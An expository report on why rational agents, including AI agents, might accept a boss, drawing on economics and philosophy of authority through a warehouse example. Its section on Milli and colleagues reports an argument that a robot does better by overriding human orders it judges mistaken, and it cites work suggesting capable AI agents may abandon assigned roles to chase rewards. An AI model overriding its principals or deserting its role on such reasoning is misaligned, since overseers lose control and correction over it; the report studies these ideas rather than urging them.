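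Oliver Williamson replied that the law treats a firm as the judge of its own internal disputes, while courts are more likely to intervene in disputes between firms (Klein 2006, *Coase and Simon Got It Right, Alchian and Demsetz Got It Wrong*). He called this "forbearance". Suppose a packer returns the forklift late and D loses a day's work. If D and the packer are separate businesses, D can sue. If both work for A, a court will normally leave the matter to A, whose decision is final. A customer has no such power over a grocer. Baudry and Tinel add that case law repeatedly shows substantial differences between labour and sales contracts.

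Raith answers the objection with a model in which an employee's promise to obey orders within an agreed range isn't legally enforceable. An employee who refuses such an order still breaks a promise, unlike a contractor who turns down a job, and may lose the benefits of employment. Alchian and Demsetz are therefore right that the employer's only sanction is to end the relationship. But an order is still an exercise of authority, because it selects a task that the worker never separately agreed to, at a wage set beforehand.

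Another reply is based on ownership. Klein cites Oliver Hart's view that when contracts are incomplete, owning an asset gives the owner the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open. If A fires D, A keeps the forklift, whereas a customer who changes grocers doesn't keep the shop. However, as Owens (2026) points out in *Authority and Agreement*, employers can set conditions on the use of their property, but this doesn't by itself entitle them to direct what an employee does. For example, A's right to keep D off the forklift doesn't include a right to send D to the loading bay.

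In a comment on Klein's post, Joe Mahoney said each side is right within its own model. A boss has nothing left to decide if contracts cover everything in advance, but if contracts have gaps, somebody needs the right to fill them. Klein agreed and said he had meant that the model with complete contracts was less realistic.

Williamson's reply depends on how courts behave, so it wouldn't automatically apply to agents outside a human legal system. But those agents could copy the arrangement. J, the enforcer in the warehouse, might refuse to hear quarrels between agents that had accepted A as their boss, so that it no longer had to find out who was supposed to have the forklift at noon.

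### Which premises depend on human limits

Simon's argument requires the parties to be uncertain about which task will turn out best, as any agent without perfect foresight will be. But capable agents may be able to write the whole plan down. They could presumably write and check longer contracts than humans can, which would leave less for a boss to decide. Private information would be harder to overcome. Two highly intelligent agents might still be unable to verify each other's costs, and daily bargaining would then fail for the same reason it fails between people.

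People might also accept bosses for reasons that Simon's model leaves out, such as a work ethic. *Hierarchy and Protestant Ethic*, a conference paper from August 2026, considers the model alongside Simon's other work on the ethical and social foundations of employment. A work ethic would make human employment weaker evidence about rational agents, as would the taste for dominance that Wentworth describes.

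Arrow's argument applies to any agents for which sending and processing messages takes time or resources, but software may need much less of either. Ten programs could exchange 90 short facts almost instantly, so they would have little reason to appoint a boss just to avoid doing so. The saving grows quickly with the number of agents, however. A million agents would need about a trillion messages to tell each other everything, compared with about two million if they went through a boss. Without a boss, each agent would also have to process nearly a million reports, though a single boss would have to process just as many.

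Hart and Moore describe four situations in which a hierarchy might be the only practical way to decide, and two of them depend on human psychology. In one, managers get an ego boost from seeing their own ideas used and don't care about money, so nobody can pay them to give way. In the other, everyone wants the same result, but each person thinks their own idea is best and won't listen to argument. Agents that valued rank only as a means and changed their minds in response to evidence would have neither problem.

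Time pressure, by contrast, can affect any agent. Hart and Moore imagine army officers in the middle of a battle who all want to win but can't consult each other. None of them knows whether the others have a plan, so the troops may receive conflicting orders. The troops can avoid confusion by obeying the general if the general has given an order, and the colonel if not. In the remaining situation, the agents know each other's ideas, but each benefits only from its own and there is no time to arrange payments. Faster agents would need less time to bargain, but events might also move faster, especially if other fast agents were causing them.

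Some decisions might also be too hard to work out in time. Hart and Moore cite a result by Merlone that, under certain conditions, finding the best allocation in their model is "NP-hard", which means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Merlone interprets hierarchy as a rule of thumb for such problems. With more computing power, agents could solve larger cases, but they would still need a rule of thumb for the largest ones. That rule wouldn't have to be a chain of command, however. Hart and Moore's army example also assumes that the soldiers will obey.

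## Why a rational agent would follow an order it disagrees with

An agent that doesn't value obedience for its own sake needs some other reason to follow orders. It might fear punishment or want to keep the commander's goodwill for future dealings. Even without these motives, it might obey because it expects the other agents to follow the order or thinks the commander knows better.

### Obeying because others will

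Suppose five of the warehouse agents, D to H, have to unload a lorry at either the north door or the south door. Each earns 10 if all five go north, 8 if all five go south, and nothing if they split up. A then announces "south". All five prefer north, and A can't punish anyone who goes there. But an agent that expects the other four to go south does best to go south too, because it earns 8 by joining them and nothing by going north alone.

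D doesn't have to be certain that the others will obey. Suppose it thinks they will either all go south, with probability p, or all go north. Going south is better if 8p > 10(1 − p), which is true when p is more than 5/9, or about 56%.

But if all five expected the others to ignore A, each would do best to ignore A too. The announcement changes what the agents do only if they already expect each other to act on it.

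An order that everyone dislikes is also easy to undo if the agents can talk. D could propose that they all go north, and the others would have good reason to expect everyone to do so, since each would gain 2 and nobody could gain by breaking the agreement. A's order holds only if the agents have no time to talk. Orders are more likely to hold when the subordinates disagree among themselves. If D and E earned more at the north door while F, G and H earned more at the south door, no proposal would suit all five, and they might follow whichever order A gave.

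### Signals that can replace a leader

Agents can sometimes coordinate without an announcement. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if they couldn't communicate with that person. Many chose Grand Central Station at noon, mainly because each expected the other to think of it too. Schelling called such an option a focal point. In the warehouse, the north door is probably the focal point because it has the higher payoff, so A's announcement has to overcome the agents' tendency to choose it.

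The mathematician Robert Aumann gave a more general account of coordination by signals in 1974. A device picks a combination of actions at random, using probabilities that everyone knows, and each agent learns only its own part. The result is a correlated equilibrium if no agent can raise its expected payoff by departing from its instruction while the others follow theirs. Each agent has to calculate that payoff using what its own instruction reveals about the others'.

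An example of the kind Aumann used shows why it can help to keep the instructions private. D and E are driving carts through the same part of the warehouse, and each can drive carefully or fast. D's payoff comes first:

| | E drives carefully | E drives fast |
|---|---|---|
| **D drives carefully** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **D drives fast** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

If a public coin toss decides which of them drives fast, each expects 4.5. A machine could instead choose with equal probability between "both careful", "only D fast" and "only E fast", and show each agent only its own instruction. If D's instruction is "careful", E is equally likely to be careful or fast, so D obeys because it expects 4 from being careful and 3.5 from driving fast. If D's instruction is "fast", D knows that E is driving carefully, so it gets 7 by obeying and 6 by disobeying. Each agent expects 5 overall, more than with the coin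 toss. If D could see that both instructions were "careful", it would drive fast and the arrangement would fail.

A boss could hand out the same private instructions, but the agents would follow them for exactly the reasons they follow the machine's.

### AI agents sharing limited capacity

In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) studied what AI agents do without a leader or a signal to divide up their requests. In each round, every agent decides whether to request a resource with limited capacity. If the requests fit within the capacity, agents that asked score +1 and agents that stayed out score −1. If there are too many requests, the scores are reversed. The agents can't communicate, but they know the number of agents, the capacity and how many agents asked in recent rounds. Mori and Johnson did 43 runs of 30 to 100 rounds each, with three or four agents.

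If four agents each flipped a coin to decide whether to ask for access to a system with room for two, three or four would ask in 5 of the 16 possible cases, overloading the system 31.25% of the time. Smaller models such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku overloaded it in 53.8% of rounds, and larger models such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 72.5%.

Mori and Johnson suggest that the agents make correlated choices because they reason in similar ways from the same history. If the correlation between any two agents' choices is ρ, the variance of total demand among N agents is 1 + (N − 1)ρ times what it would be if they chose independently. With four agents and a correlation of 0.5, the variance is 2.5 times as large.

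Correlation can't be the whole explanation, because the agents were also too eager. At least three agents must have asked in the 72.5% of rounds with an overload, so average demand was at least 2.2, which is above capacity. Some of this eagerness came from the personalities that Mori and Johnson gave the agents. With three agents and room for one, a group of optimists overloaded the system 89% of the time and a risk-averse group 25%. Mori and Johnson warn that personalities and other settings varied between runs along with model size, so the comparison between large and small models is weak evidence that capability makes coordination worse.

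In a related experiment with seven agents built on much smaller models, *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) found that the effect of sophistication depended on scarcity. Independent random choices caused the fewest overloads when there was room for fewer than about half the agents, but diverse agents that adapted did better when there was room for more.

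A rota would have prevented the overloads in Mori and Johnson's game. For example, two agents could ask in odd rounds and the other two in even rounds. But the scoring gives agents little reason to follow the rota, because an agent whose turn it is to stay out scores −1 whether it stays out or asks and causes an overload.

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) tested signals directly, using newer models, in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*. Nine agents each had a job to send to one of two simulated servers, one with room for six jobs and the other for two. All saw the same correct evidence that the larger server was working again. Agents running on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol all chose the larger server, so the group completed six jobs when it could have completed eight.

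Ezaki and colleagues then gave the agents random numbers without saying what they were for. When all nine GPT-6.1 Sol agents saw the same number, they completed 5.12 jobs on average. When each saw a different number, the average rose to 7.25, because agents with high numbers tended to choose the smaller server. A shared signal can therefore make things worse if it leads everyone to the same choice when they need to spread out. The different numbers didn't help Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, whose agents all chose the larger server. When an explicit rule assigned agents with numbers below 0.22 to the smaller server and the rest to the larger one, both models completed 7.46 jobs on average.

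A commander could get all eight jobs done by sending seven agents to the larger server and two to the smaller. None of them would gain by disobeying. An agent sent to the larger server has a 6/7 chance of success, which would fall to 2/3 if it became the third agent at the smaller one. An agent sent to the smaller server is certain to succeed, and its chance would fall to 3/4 if it switched. But the agents could also complete eight jobs without a commander by numbering themselves from one to nine and agreeing that the first two will always use the smaller server.

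### What a leader adds

A rule like this has to exist before the situation it settles, but a leader can respond to something nobody planned for. If the right way to unload a lorry depends on 20 yes-or-no facts, such as whether a door is jammed or a pallet is leaking, there are more than a million possible situations. Writing a rule for each in advance would be a lot of work, but a leader only has to deal with the one that arises.

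Capable software agents could avoid writing the list by all running the same program to work out a plan from the facts, but they would all need the same facts. If D has seen that the north door is jammed and E hasn't, the program will send D south and E north. D would have to tell the others about the door and make sure they had all received the message before anyone moved. If a leader can see the door, a single announcement of "south" is faster, as Arrow's argument about short messages implies.

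The leader doesn't have to be the same agent every time. The five could agree that whoever first notices a problem announces the plan, which would give each of them occasional authority without a permanent rank. They would still need a way to choose between simultaneous announcements. They might decide that D's announcement overrides E's and E's overrides F's, but that would be a seniority list like the ones in Hart and Moore's model.

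### Experiments with human leaders

Economists often study leadership with weak-link games, in which everyone's payoff depends on the lowest contribution. Suppose each agent chooses to work between 0 and 4 hours, and its payoff is 6 times the lowest number of hours anyone chose, minus 5 for each hour it works. Each agent gets 4 if they all choose 4 hours and 0 if they all choose 0, but an agent that chooses 4 when someone else chooses 0 loses 20. Any number of hours is an equilibrium if everyone chooses it.

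If the others will choose either 4 or 0, choosing 4 is worthwhile only if the chance that they all choose 4 is above 5/6. An agent with one partner must therefore be about 83% sure that the partner will choose 4, while an agent with nine partners who choose independently must be about 98% sure of each. This makes high effort much harder to sustain in large groups, even if everyone understands the game.

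*The Illusion of Leadership* (Weber, Camerer and colleagues, 2001) tested whether a leader could overcome this problem. After people had played two or three rounds of a coordination game, the experimenters picked one of them at random to give a speech urging the group to choose the efficient action. Groups of two then coordinated, but groups of ten failed to. Earlier experiments had found that small groups almost always coordinate anyway, so the speech may not have caused their success. Participants still credited the leaders of small groups for success and blamed those of large groups for failure. If people often make this mistake, the widespread belief that groups need a boss to coordinate is weaker evidence of that need than it seems.

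The managers in Brandts and Cooper's *It's What You Say, Not What You Pay* had more success. Employees in experimental companies played a weak-link game, and a 2005 version of the paper reports that coordination invariably broke down when managers didn't intervene. Managers could raise the financial reward for coordinating or send messages, and messages worked better. The most effective approach was to ask for a specific, high level of effort, point out that everyone would benefit and imply that the employees were well paid. Still, 9 of the 27 groups with a communicating manager failed completely over the last five rounds.

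These managers could control pay as well as communicate, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone obeyed them because of their position. An agent can also lead without giving orders. In the experiment described in *Leadership by example in the weak-link game*, one of four players chose publicly before the others. This only sometimes helped the group reach a better outcome.

Followers also have to believe a leader who gives orders, which is harder when the leader, unlike a lamp that signals who goes first down an aisle, has something to gain. *Fool Me Once* (Cooper, Hamman and Weber, 2020) studied leaders who knew how profitable a joint investment would be and could recommend it to followers who didn't know. The leaders often stood to gain more from the investment than the followers did, and they sometimes held back from recommending investments that could have been profitable in order to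 protect their credibility.

### Obeying because the commander knows better

Suppose now that D is working alone, so it doesn't matter what the other agents do. A orders D to shelve the heavy pallets first, and D thinks this is a mistake. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asks what could justify subjecting one's will to someone else's in this way.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wolff holds that every rational person has a duty to judge for themselves whether each action is right, and that anyone who obeys a command regardless of its merits violates this duty. He concludes that no political authority with a claim to obedience is legitimate. Some other anarchists think people can bind themselves to obey by consenting, but Wolff disagrees.

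Raz replies with the normal justification thesis. It holds that someone normally has authority over you if you would act better on the reasons you already have by treating their directives as binding than by judging for yourself. He adds that directives should be based on those same reasons. Under this thesis, people have authority only over those who would do better by obeying them, and only on matters where that is true. Raz therefore doubts that states have all the authority they claim.

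Suppose D chooses the better shelving plan on 70% of days and A does so on 80%, and their mistakes are independent. They disagree on 38% of days, and A is right on about 63% of those. D therefore does better by obeying even when it thinks A is wrong. If D obeyed only when it agreed with A, it would be right 70% of the time, the same as if it ignored A.

Critics such as Heidi Hurd object to Raz's idea that an order excludes other reasons, because they think it can't be rational to ignore the facts of the case. Raz answers that people can look out for clear cases in which they should override a directive, and follow it otherwise. D might be able to do this. Suppose that on one day in five the choice is unusually easy for D, which then gets it right 90% of the time, compared with 65% on other days. If A is right 80% of the time on both kinds of day, D should follow its own judgment on the easy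 days and obey on the rest, which would make it right 82% of the time.

Wolff's argument rests on a moral duty to decide for oneself, so it has little force for an instrumentally rational agent. Raz allows that deciding for oneself sometimes matters more than deciding well. For example, it might be better for people to choose their own friends even if government psychologists could choose better ones. This exception wouldn't apply to an agent that valued autonomy only as a means to other goals.

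Raz's argument gives D a reason to do what A recommends, but not necessarily a reason to have A as a boss. In the shelving example, D would do just as well if A posted its opinion on a noticeboard. The philosopher Stephen Darwall makes a similar objection using the example of a financial adviser. A client might make more money by always following the adviser's instructions, but the adviser has no right to demand this, and the client doesn't have to answer to the adviser for ignoring them.

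Someone might also do better by obeying a commander whose aims they oppose. Thomas Christiano adapts a story in which the Nazis ask George, who opposes them, to run a chemical weapons factory. George accepts because he would be worse at the job than anyone else they could find, so obeying them will slow production. Christiano doesn't think this gives the Nazis any authority over George, but the example shows that obedience can keep a chain of command going without serving its purpose.

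### When obedience costs value

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a subordinate that learns from orders. A human and a robot want the same outcome, but only the human knows exactly what makes an outcome good. At each step the human gives an order, and the robot decides whether to follow it. The human sometimes makes mistakes, and gives order *a* with a probability proportional to exp(*Q*(*a*)/β), where *Q*(*a*) is the value of the action and β measures how erratic the human is. If β is 2 and one of two options is worth 2 more than the other, the human orders the better one about 73% of the time.

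The robot treats orders as evidence of what the human wants. Suppose A's past orders suggest that A cares a lot about urgency and little about weight. Then A tells D to send a heavy, non-urgent parcel before a light, urgent one. D might reasonably conclude that A has made a mistake and send the urgent parcel first.

Milli and colleagues prove that a robot with a correct model of the human does at least as well on average by acting on its best estimate of what the human wants as it would by always obeying. The two policies do equally well only if they always lead to the same actions, which happens if the human never makes mistakes. As the robot learns more, it eventually follows only the orders that are best. The more erratic the human, the more the robot gains in the long run from disobeying, but the longer it takes to learn what the human wants.

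The result depends on the robot having the right model. Suppose A also cares about keeping food cold, but D's model includes only urgency and weight. If the heavy parcel contains frozen food, D will mistake a good order for a bad one and ruin the food. In the simulations, robots whose models left out relevant factors disobeyed too much and sometimes did worse than fully obedient ones. Robots that considered extra, irrelevant factors were more obedient than they needed to be but still did better than fully obedient ones.

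Milli and colleagues suggest that a robot could check its model by obeying for a trial period. With one of their methods for estimating the human's preferences, the robot should nearly always agree with the first order, because it has no other evidence yet. If it often finds that no preferences in its model could explain a first order, its model is probably missing something and it should keep obeying. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience until then. Later work on refusal by robots includes *When Robots Say No* (2025), which cites their paper and presents a benchmark for "ethical disobedience".

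The proof also assumes that the robot and the human share a goal. If D and A wanted different things, understanding A's wishes better wouldn't give D a reason to fulfil them. And in many organizations the subordinates know more than their superiors. *Managerial Leadership, Truth-Telling, and Efficient Coordination* (Brandts and Cooper, 2025) models this situation with a game in which two agents know the state of the world and their manager doesn't.

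### Which reasons need a commander

Some orders get no support from either reason. Suppose A tells all ten warehouse agents to clean the loading bay. Each agent that cleans loses 3 points and gives each of the ten 1 point. If everyone obeys, each gains a net 7 points. If D alone stays away, it gains 9. D would therefore skip the cleaning even if it trusted the others to obey and agreed that the order was good for the group.

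The philosopher Christopher Wellman faces a similar problem in explaining why people should obey the state, since one citizen's disobedience usually makes no noticeable difference. He argues that those who benefit from a joint effort owe it their fair share. A purely instrumental agent would need some other reason to obey. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests that more capable AI agents might abandon their assigned roles to pursue rewards, as one would expect of a purely instrumental agent whose role didn't serve its goals.

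A signal can replace a commander when agents only need to match each other or spread out in situations they can foresee. Advice is enough when an agent works alone and someone else knows better. The case for a commander is stronger when agents must act together on a plan that depends on facts they don't all have, and there is no time to discuss it.

Suppose D to H earn something only if all five choose the right plan. As before, A is right 80% of the time, and each of the five has an easy day one day in five, when its own judgment is right 90% of the time. If they always obey A, they succeed on 80% of days. Suppose instead they treat A's order as advice, and each overrules it when it disagrees on its own easy days. When A is right, any given agent has a 2% chance of wrongly overruling it, so all five follow the order about 90% of the time. Overall, they succeed on only 72% of days. Overruling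 A on easy days helped D when it worked alone, but it makes the group less successful here.

D can obey in this case without being loyal or giving up its judgment, because it gains nothing by going to the other door alone, even if it is sure that A is wrong. But D would also gain nothing by going alone if A were right only 60% of the time and D 70%. All five would then do better if D announced the plan, but D couldn't bring that about by disobeying while the others still followed A.

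## Whether the agent at the top can know enough

The argument that an agent should obey its commander because the commander knows better holds only if the commander does know better. In the shelving example, A chose the right plan more often than D did. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that the person on the spot is better placed to make many decisions.

### Knowledge that is out of date when it arrives

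In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued against the central planning of whole economies. The relevant facts are scattered among many people, he wrote, and no single mind ever has them all. If one did, finding the best use of resources would be purely a problem of logic. He allowed that a well-chosen group of experts might have the best scientific knowledge, but they would still lack "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which machine is idle or which steamer has room for more cargo.

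Much of this knowledge is useful only briefly. Hayek thought economic problems arise only because things change, so a plan made from last week's facts may not fit this week's. He also thought a central authority would have to work with statistics, which lump together things that differ in location or quality. A's figures might show forty pallets of tiles in the warehouse, while D knows six are stuck behind a broken shelf.

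To decide well, D needs to know what is happening elsewhere as well as locally. Hayek's answer was the price system. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and users economize on it, without needing to know whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for tin. He added that even a mind with complete information would need to give each resource a number that worked like a price, since it couldn't rework the entire plan after every small change. An all-knowing A might therefore calculate prices too, though it could use them to decide which orders to give.

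Hayek's argument is partly about speed. If A were faster and had better sensors, it could collect some of the facts before they went out of date. Facts that A doesn't know to ask about are a harder problem. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) describes simulated planners that see demand through a noisy signal, with a correction from local information, and states that this is not yet a problem of discovery. Noise makes the planners' numbers less accurate, but the planners still know which numbers they need.

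### Combining reports in a tree

Later economists worked out how quickly a group could combine scattered facts. Radner (1993), in *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing*, modelled managers as information processors with limited capacity. He judged a network by how many processors it used and how long it took to turn information into a decision. Schulte and Grüner (2003), in *Speed and Quality of Collective Decision Making, I*, restate his fastest design.

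Suppose four agents, D, E, F and G, have to add up the stock on 40 shelves, and each can process one number per step. Each takes ten shelves and has a subtotal after ten steps. E then passes its subtotal to D, and G passes its subtotal to F, and D and F add these to their own in the eleventh step. F passes its result to D, which adds it in the twelfth step. One agent working alone would need 40 steps.

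In general, *P* processors combine *N* items in *N*/*P* + log₂ *P* steps, provided *P* is a power of 2 and the items divide evenly. For 1,024 items, the formula gives these times:

| Processors | Steps |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 |
| 16 | 68 |
| 64 | 22 |
| 256 | 12 |
| 512 | 11 |

The time needed depends heavily on the shape of the tree. If all the other processors report directly to one manager, who does no counting, the time is *N*/(*P* − 1) + *P* − 1. For 1,024 items, the shortest possible time is 64 steps, with 33 processors. With 65 processors it takes 80, because the manager has to read 64 reports. Wentworth's complaint that companies wait for their top executives fits this flat arrangement well. In Radner's tree, the agent at the top first counts like everyone else, then receives only a few reports.

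The tree is an information hierarchy, so no agent in it needs the right to command the others, and any of the four could have had D's place. It works only when items can be combined in any order, as in adding numbers or finding the largest. Designing a new warehouse layout is harder to divide in this way.

Radner's formula allows a test of Wentworth's claim that an AI able to run a large hierarchy would do all the work itself. A single processor 64 times as fast as the others would finish in the time an ordinary processor takes for 16 steps, while 64 ordinary processors in a tree need 22 steps. The single processor is faster because it doesn't have to combine results from others. Wentworth is right if the choice is between one very fast mind and many slow ones with the same total capacity. But a mind only ten times as fast as the others would take the equivalent of about 102 steps, so it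 would finish sooner by sharing the work, even though it could do everything alone.

The agent at the top might share the work with copies of itself. If the copies had the same goals, they would have no conflicts for an authority to settle. The arithmetic is the same whether they count as one mind or 64.

Splitting up the work can also reduce mistakes. Schulte and Grüner study a group that picks the best of many options by comparing them in pairs, when each comparison may go wrong. If an agent makes the wrong choice in 10% of comparisons, their assumptions imply that 64 agents in Radner's tree find the best of 1,024 options about 24% of the time, while an agent working alone finds it less than 1% of the time. The best option may have to win more than a thousand comparisons in a row when one agent works alone, but never more than 21 in the tree. Splitting the work would not improve accuracy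 if agents never made mistakes.

The formula covers a single set of data, but Hayek was worried about facts that keep changing. Suppose each of the 1,024 facts has a 1% chance of changing at each step. After 22 steps, about 80% of them still hold, but after 1,024 steps, almost none do. So the tree can keep A informed when one agent alone couldn't. If the chance is 10% per step, though, only about 10% of the facts still hold after 22 steps, and even the tree is too slow.

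Van Zandt and Radner (1999), in *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale*, find that large organizations are at a disadvantage because processing delays make them use less recent information. Van Zandt's *Structure and Returns to Scale of Realtime Hierarchical Resource Allocation* finds that the best hierarchies are smaller when conditions change faster. Hierarchies can grow larger if lower offices make some decisions, but eventually the top office costs more to run than its work is worth. Fast AI agents would shorten the delays, though they might also make conditions change faster.

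### Passing up the hard problems

Workers can also pass individual problems up a hierarchy. In Garicano (2000), *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production*, production workers learn to solve the most common or easiest problems and pass the rest to specialists. This saves training, because most workers never have to learn about the rare problems.

Suppose nine warehouse agents each meet 100 problems a month. Eighty are common, such as a torn label, and 20 are unusual, such as a chemical leak. Keeping up with the common problems costs an agent $10 a month, and keeping up with the unusual ones costs another $90. If all nine keep up with both kinds, they spend $900 a month. If they learn only about the common problems and A, the agent at the top, learns about both kinds, the total falls to $190. The nine then have to take 180 problems a month to A. This arrangement is cheaper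 as long as each question costs less than about $4, including A's time.

Garicano finds that a hierarchy is a natural way to do this when it is hard to match problems with those who can solve them. If D knew immediately which specialist to ask, it could ask that one directly, and the specialists wouldn't need a hierarchy. Like Radner's tree, this hierarchy doesn't require anyone to give orders, since A could sell its answers to D as an independent consultant.

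*The Returns to Knowledge Hierarchies* uses a related model to study the earnings and organization of US lawyers, and estimates that hierarchical production raises the industry's productivity by at least 30%. The gain comes from using other lawyers' time to apply one lawyer's knowledge, but this doesn't show that the other lawyers have to be subordinates.

AI agents could have much less reason to keep this kind of hierarchy, because once one has learned to deal with chemical leaks, the others might be able to copy what it knows for almost nothing. But if only a large, expensive model can solve the unusual problems, it would still make sense for cheaper agents to handle the common ones and pass the rest up, provided they don't lose too much detail in doing so.

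### Letting better-informed subordinates decide

The agents in Radner's tree report honestly, but D might not if its goals differ from A's. Suppose the best time for A to load a lorry is equally likely to be any moment between noon and midnight, and only D knows when it is. D would always like loading to start an hour later than that. A's loss is the square of the number of hours between the actual start and A's best time.

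If A decides without asking D, it should choose 6 p.m., and its loss averages 12. If it lets D decide, loading is always an hour late and the loss is 1. A could also ask D for the best time before deciding, but D would name a time an hour too late if A believed the answer, and would add another hour if A subtracted one.

D can credibly tell A only whether the best time is before or after 4 p.m. A then chooses 2 p.m. or 8 p.m., and its cost averages 4. D has no reason to lie. When A's best time is exactly 4 p.m., D wants to start at 5 p.m., which is equally far from both options, so D prefers 2 p.m. when A's best time is earlier and 8 p.m. when it is later. A therefore does better to hand D the decision than to ask D for information and decide itself.

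If D wanted to start four hours later, letting it decide would give A a loss of 16. D could no longer tell A anything useful, so A would do best to choose 6 p.m., with an average loss of 12. Delegating is better in this example when the two disagree by less than about three and a half hours.

Dessein (2002) shows that a boss prefers to delegate a decision rather than ask the subordinate for information and then decide, unless their conflict of interest is large relative to the boss's uncertainty. Keeping a veto over the subordinate's decision usually makes the boss worse off, except when the conflict is extreme. In some cases the boss does best by giving control to an intermediary. This might explain why some middle managers exist, if their aims lie between those of the boss and the subordinate.

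Deimen and Szalay describe a case in which the uninformed party takes the informed party's advice at face value, so the informed party gets its way regardless of who has formal authority. Alonso (2009), in *Shared Control and Strategic Communication*, finds that when activities complement each other, a boss can always get more informative reports by sharing control over them with the subordinate.

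A need for coordination may not favour a central decision when A knows less, because the agents reporting to A can gain by exaggerating. Suppose D wants to start work at 1 p.m., the packers want to start at 5 p.m., and everyone loses if they start at different times. If A chooses the midpoint of their requests, they start at 3 p.m. But D can bring the start forward to 1 p.m. by claiming that it needs to begin at 9 a.m. The packers can exaggerate in the other direction, so A learns little from either side.

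If D and the packers each choose their own starting time, and a mismatch would do serious harm, each has more reason to tell the other its real plans. In *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?*, Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek find that a greater need for coordination improves communication between divisions but worsens communication with headquarters. Decentralized decisions can therefore be better even when coordination is extremely important.

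In a model with two divisions, Deimen (2023) finds that central decisions are often best when both divisions matter about equally to headquarters. If one division matters more, letting that division decide can be better. Sometimes the less important division should decide because it is better informed.

In these models, someone at the top still chooses who makes each decision. A hierarchy can therefore survive even if A knows too little to give useful orders, as long as the others accept A's right to assign decisions. But if A delegates nearly everything, the others lose little by leaving, unless A provides something else they need.

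### Managers with a wider view

A manager can know less than each subordinate about that subordinate's work but more about the whole. *An Agent-Based Model of Hierarchical Information-Sharing Organizations in Asynchronous Environments* (Rhodes, Crabtree and Freeman, 2024) simulates this situation, with workers who know more about local conditions and managers who know more about overall conditions. Both learn in simple ways as the environment changes. Conditions change everywhere at once in some simulations and at different times in different places in others.

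A manager's overview is clearly useful when all areas change together. If most of a warehouse has become busy, an agent can expect its own area to be busy soon. But when areas change at different times, most of the warehouse may be busy while that agent's area is quiet. Rhodes and colleagues found that groups with managers did better than groups without them in many environments of both kinds.

In environments where changes were less synchronized, however, this was true only if workers could judge whether the manager's information was accurate and relevant to them. Workers who were not free to do so did worse than groups with no manager. In the earlier example, by contrast, five agents succeeded less often when they sometimes overruled A. Those five had to choose the same plan, so they all failed if one chose differently, whereas local conditions gave the simulated workers good reason to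 act differently from each other.

Rhodes and colleagues describe their groups as command hierarchies, but agents in the model couldn't punish each other and had no social power. According to the model's documentation, *Hierarchical information-sharing organizations in asynchronous environments*, the structure consisted only of communication between workers and managers, which makes it an information hierarchy in this report's terms. The simulation therefore supports having someone with an overview, but it gives workers little reason to obey that person.

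A hierarchy can also help when its members keep changing. An earlier paper, *Organizational Learning and Personnel Turnover*, used a simulation to compare teams with hierarchies. Teams generally learned faster and better, but high turnover harmed hierarchies less, particularly when the task couldn't be broken into parts. This might matter for AI agents that start each job with no memory of the last one, although storing their experience in shared files could serve the same purpose as a hierarchy.

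### Whether AI moves local knowledge to the centre

Hayek assumed that much local knowledge would stay with the people who had it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI is changing this. Software can learn from records of what experts do, including skills the experts can't put into words, and what it learns can be copied to headquarters at almost no cost. It can also process far more information than a human executive. They conclude that powerful AI would make central control more attractive.

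Their model compares two ways of owning assets. In a chain of two cafés, for example, either headquarters owns both or each local manager owns one. Headquarters and the managers first choose how much effort to invest, for example in learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. They can't write contracts for this effort in advance. They then divide the proceeds by the Shapley value, which gives each party the average of what it adds over all the orders in which the parties could join.

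A manager who owns a café can earn something even if talks with headquarters fail, and so has more reason to invest effort. Central ownership has a different advantage, because headquarters can coordinate the two cafés. Let λ be the factor by which coordination multiplies the value of extra effort. Let α be the share of that value, without coordination, that a manager can realize without headquarters. Central ownership is then certain to be better if

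λ > 1 + 3α.

If managers can realize a fifth of the value alone, coordination has to raise the value of effort by more than 60%.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig then add local knowledge by assuming that a café is useless to anyone who lacks the manager's knowledge of it. If that knowledge can't be transferred, local ownership is always better in the model, however valuable coordination would be. If AI makes the knowledge transferable, headquarters can own both the café and the knowledge, and the condition above applies again.

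Headquarters also has to process what it knows. With *N* managers, each with one asset, and room to process only *K* of the assets, the condition becomes

λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

Suppose there are ten cafés and α is again a fifth. Then λ must exceed 6.2 if headquarters can process information about only two of them, but only about 1.24 if it can process information about all ten.

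Some companies centralized decisions of this kind long before modern AI. In the 1980s, the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used software to tell each shop when to mix dough, when to bake and when to hand out free samples. Co-founder Debbi Fields said the manager's job was "to execute the plan – not to plan". Walmart linked its stores by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each store would stock. These cases count against Hayek's view that a centre can work only with statistics, since Walmart's headquarters could see sales of individual products.

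Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also point to growing concentration. The four largest firms' share of US retail rose from less than 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. Firms that invest heavily in information technology have tended to grow larger, mainly in sales rather than staff. This is weaker evidence, because a firm can grow for many reasons, and a large firm may still let its shops decide what to stock.

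The model also assumes that the two managers can't work together without headquarters. Suppose they can, and that they get the same gain from coordinating their cafés. Under the model's rule for dividing the proceeds, central ownership is then certain to be better only if λ is above (1 + 2α)/(1 − α). The threshold rises from 1.6 to 1.75 when α is a fifth, and from 2.5 to 4 when α is a half. If agents are as good at coordinating directly as Wentworth expects, the case for central ownership is weaker than the original formula suggests.

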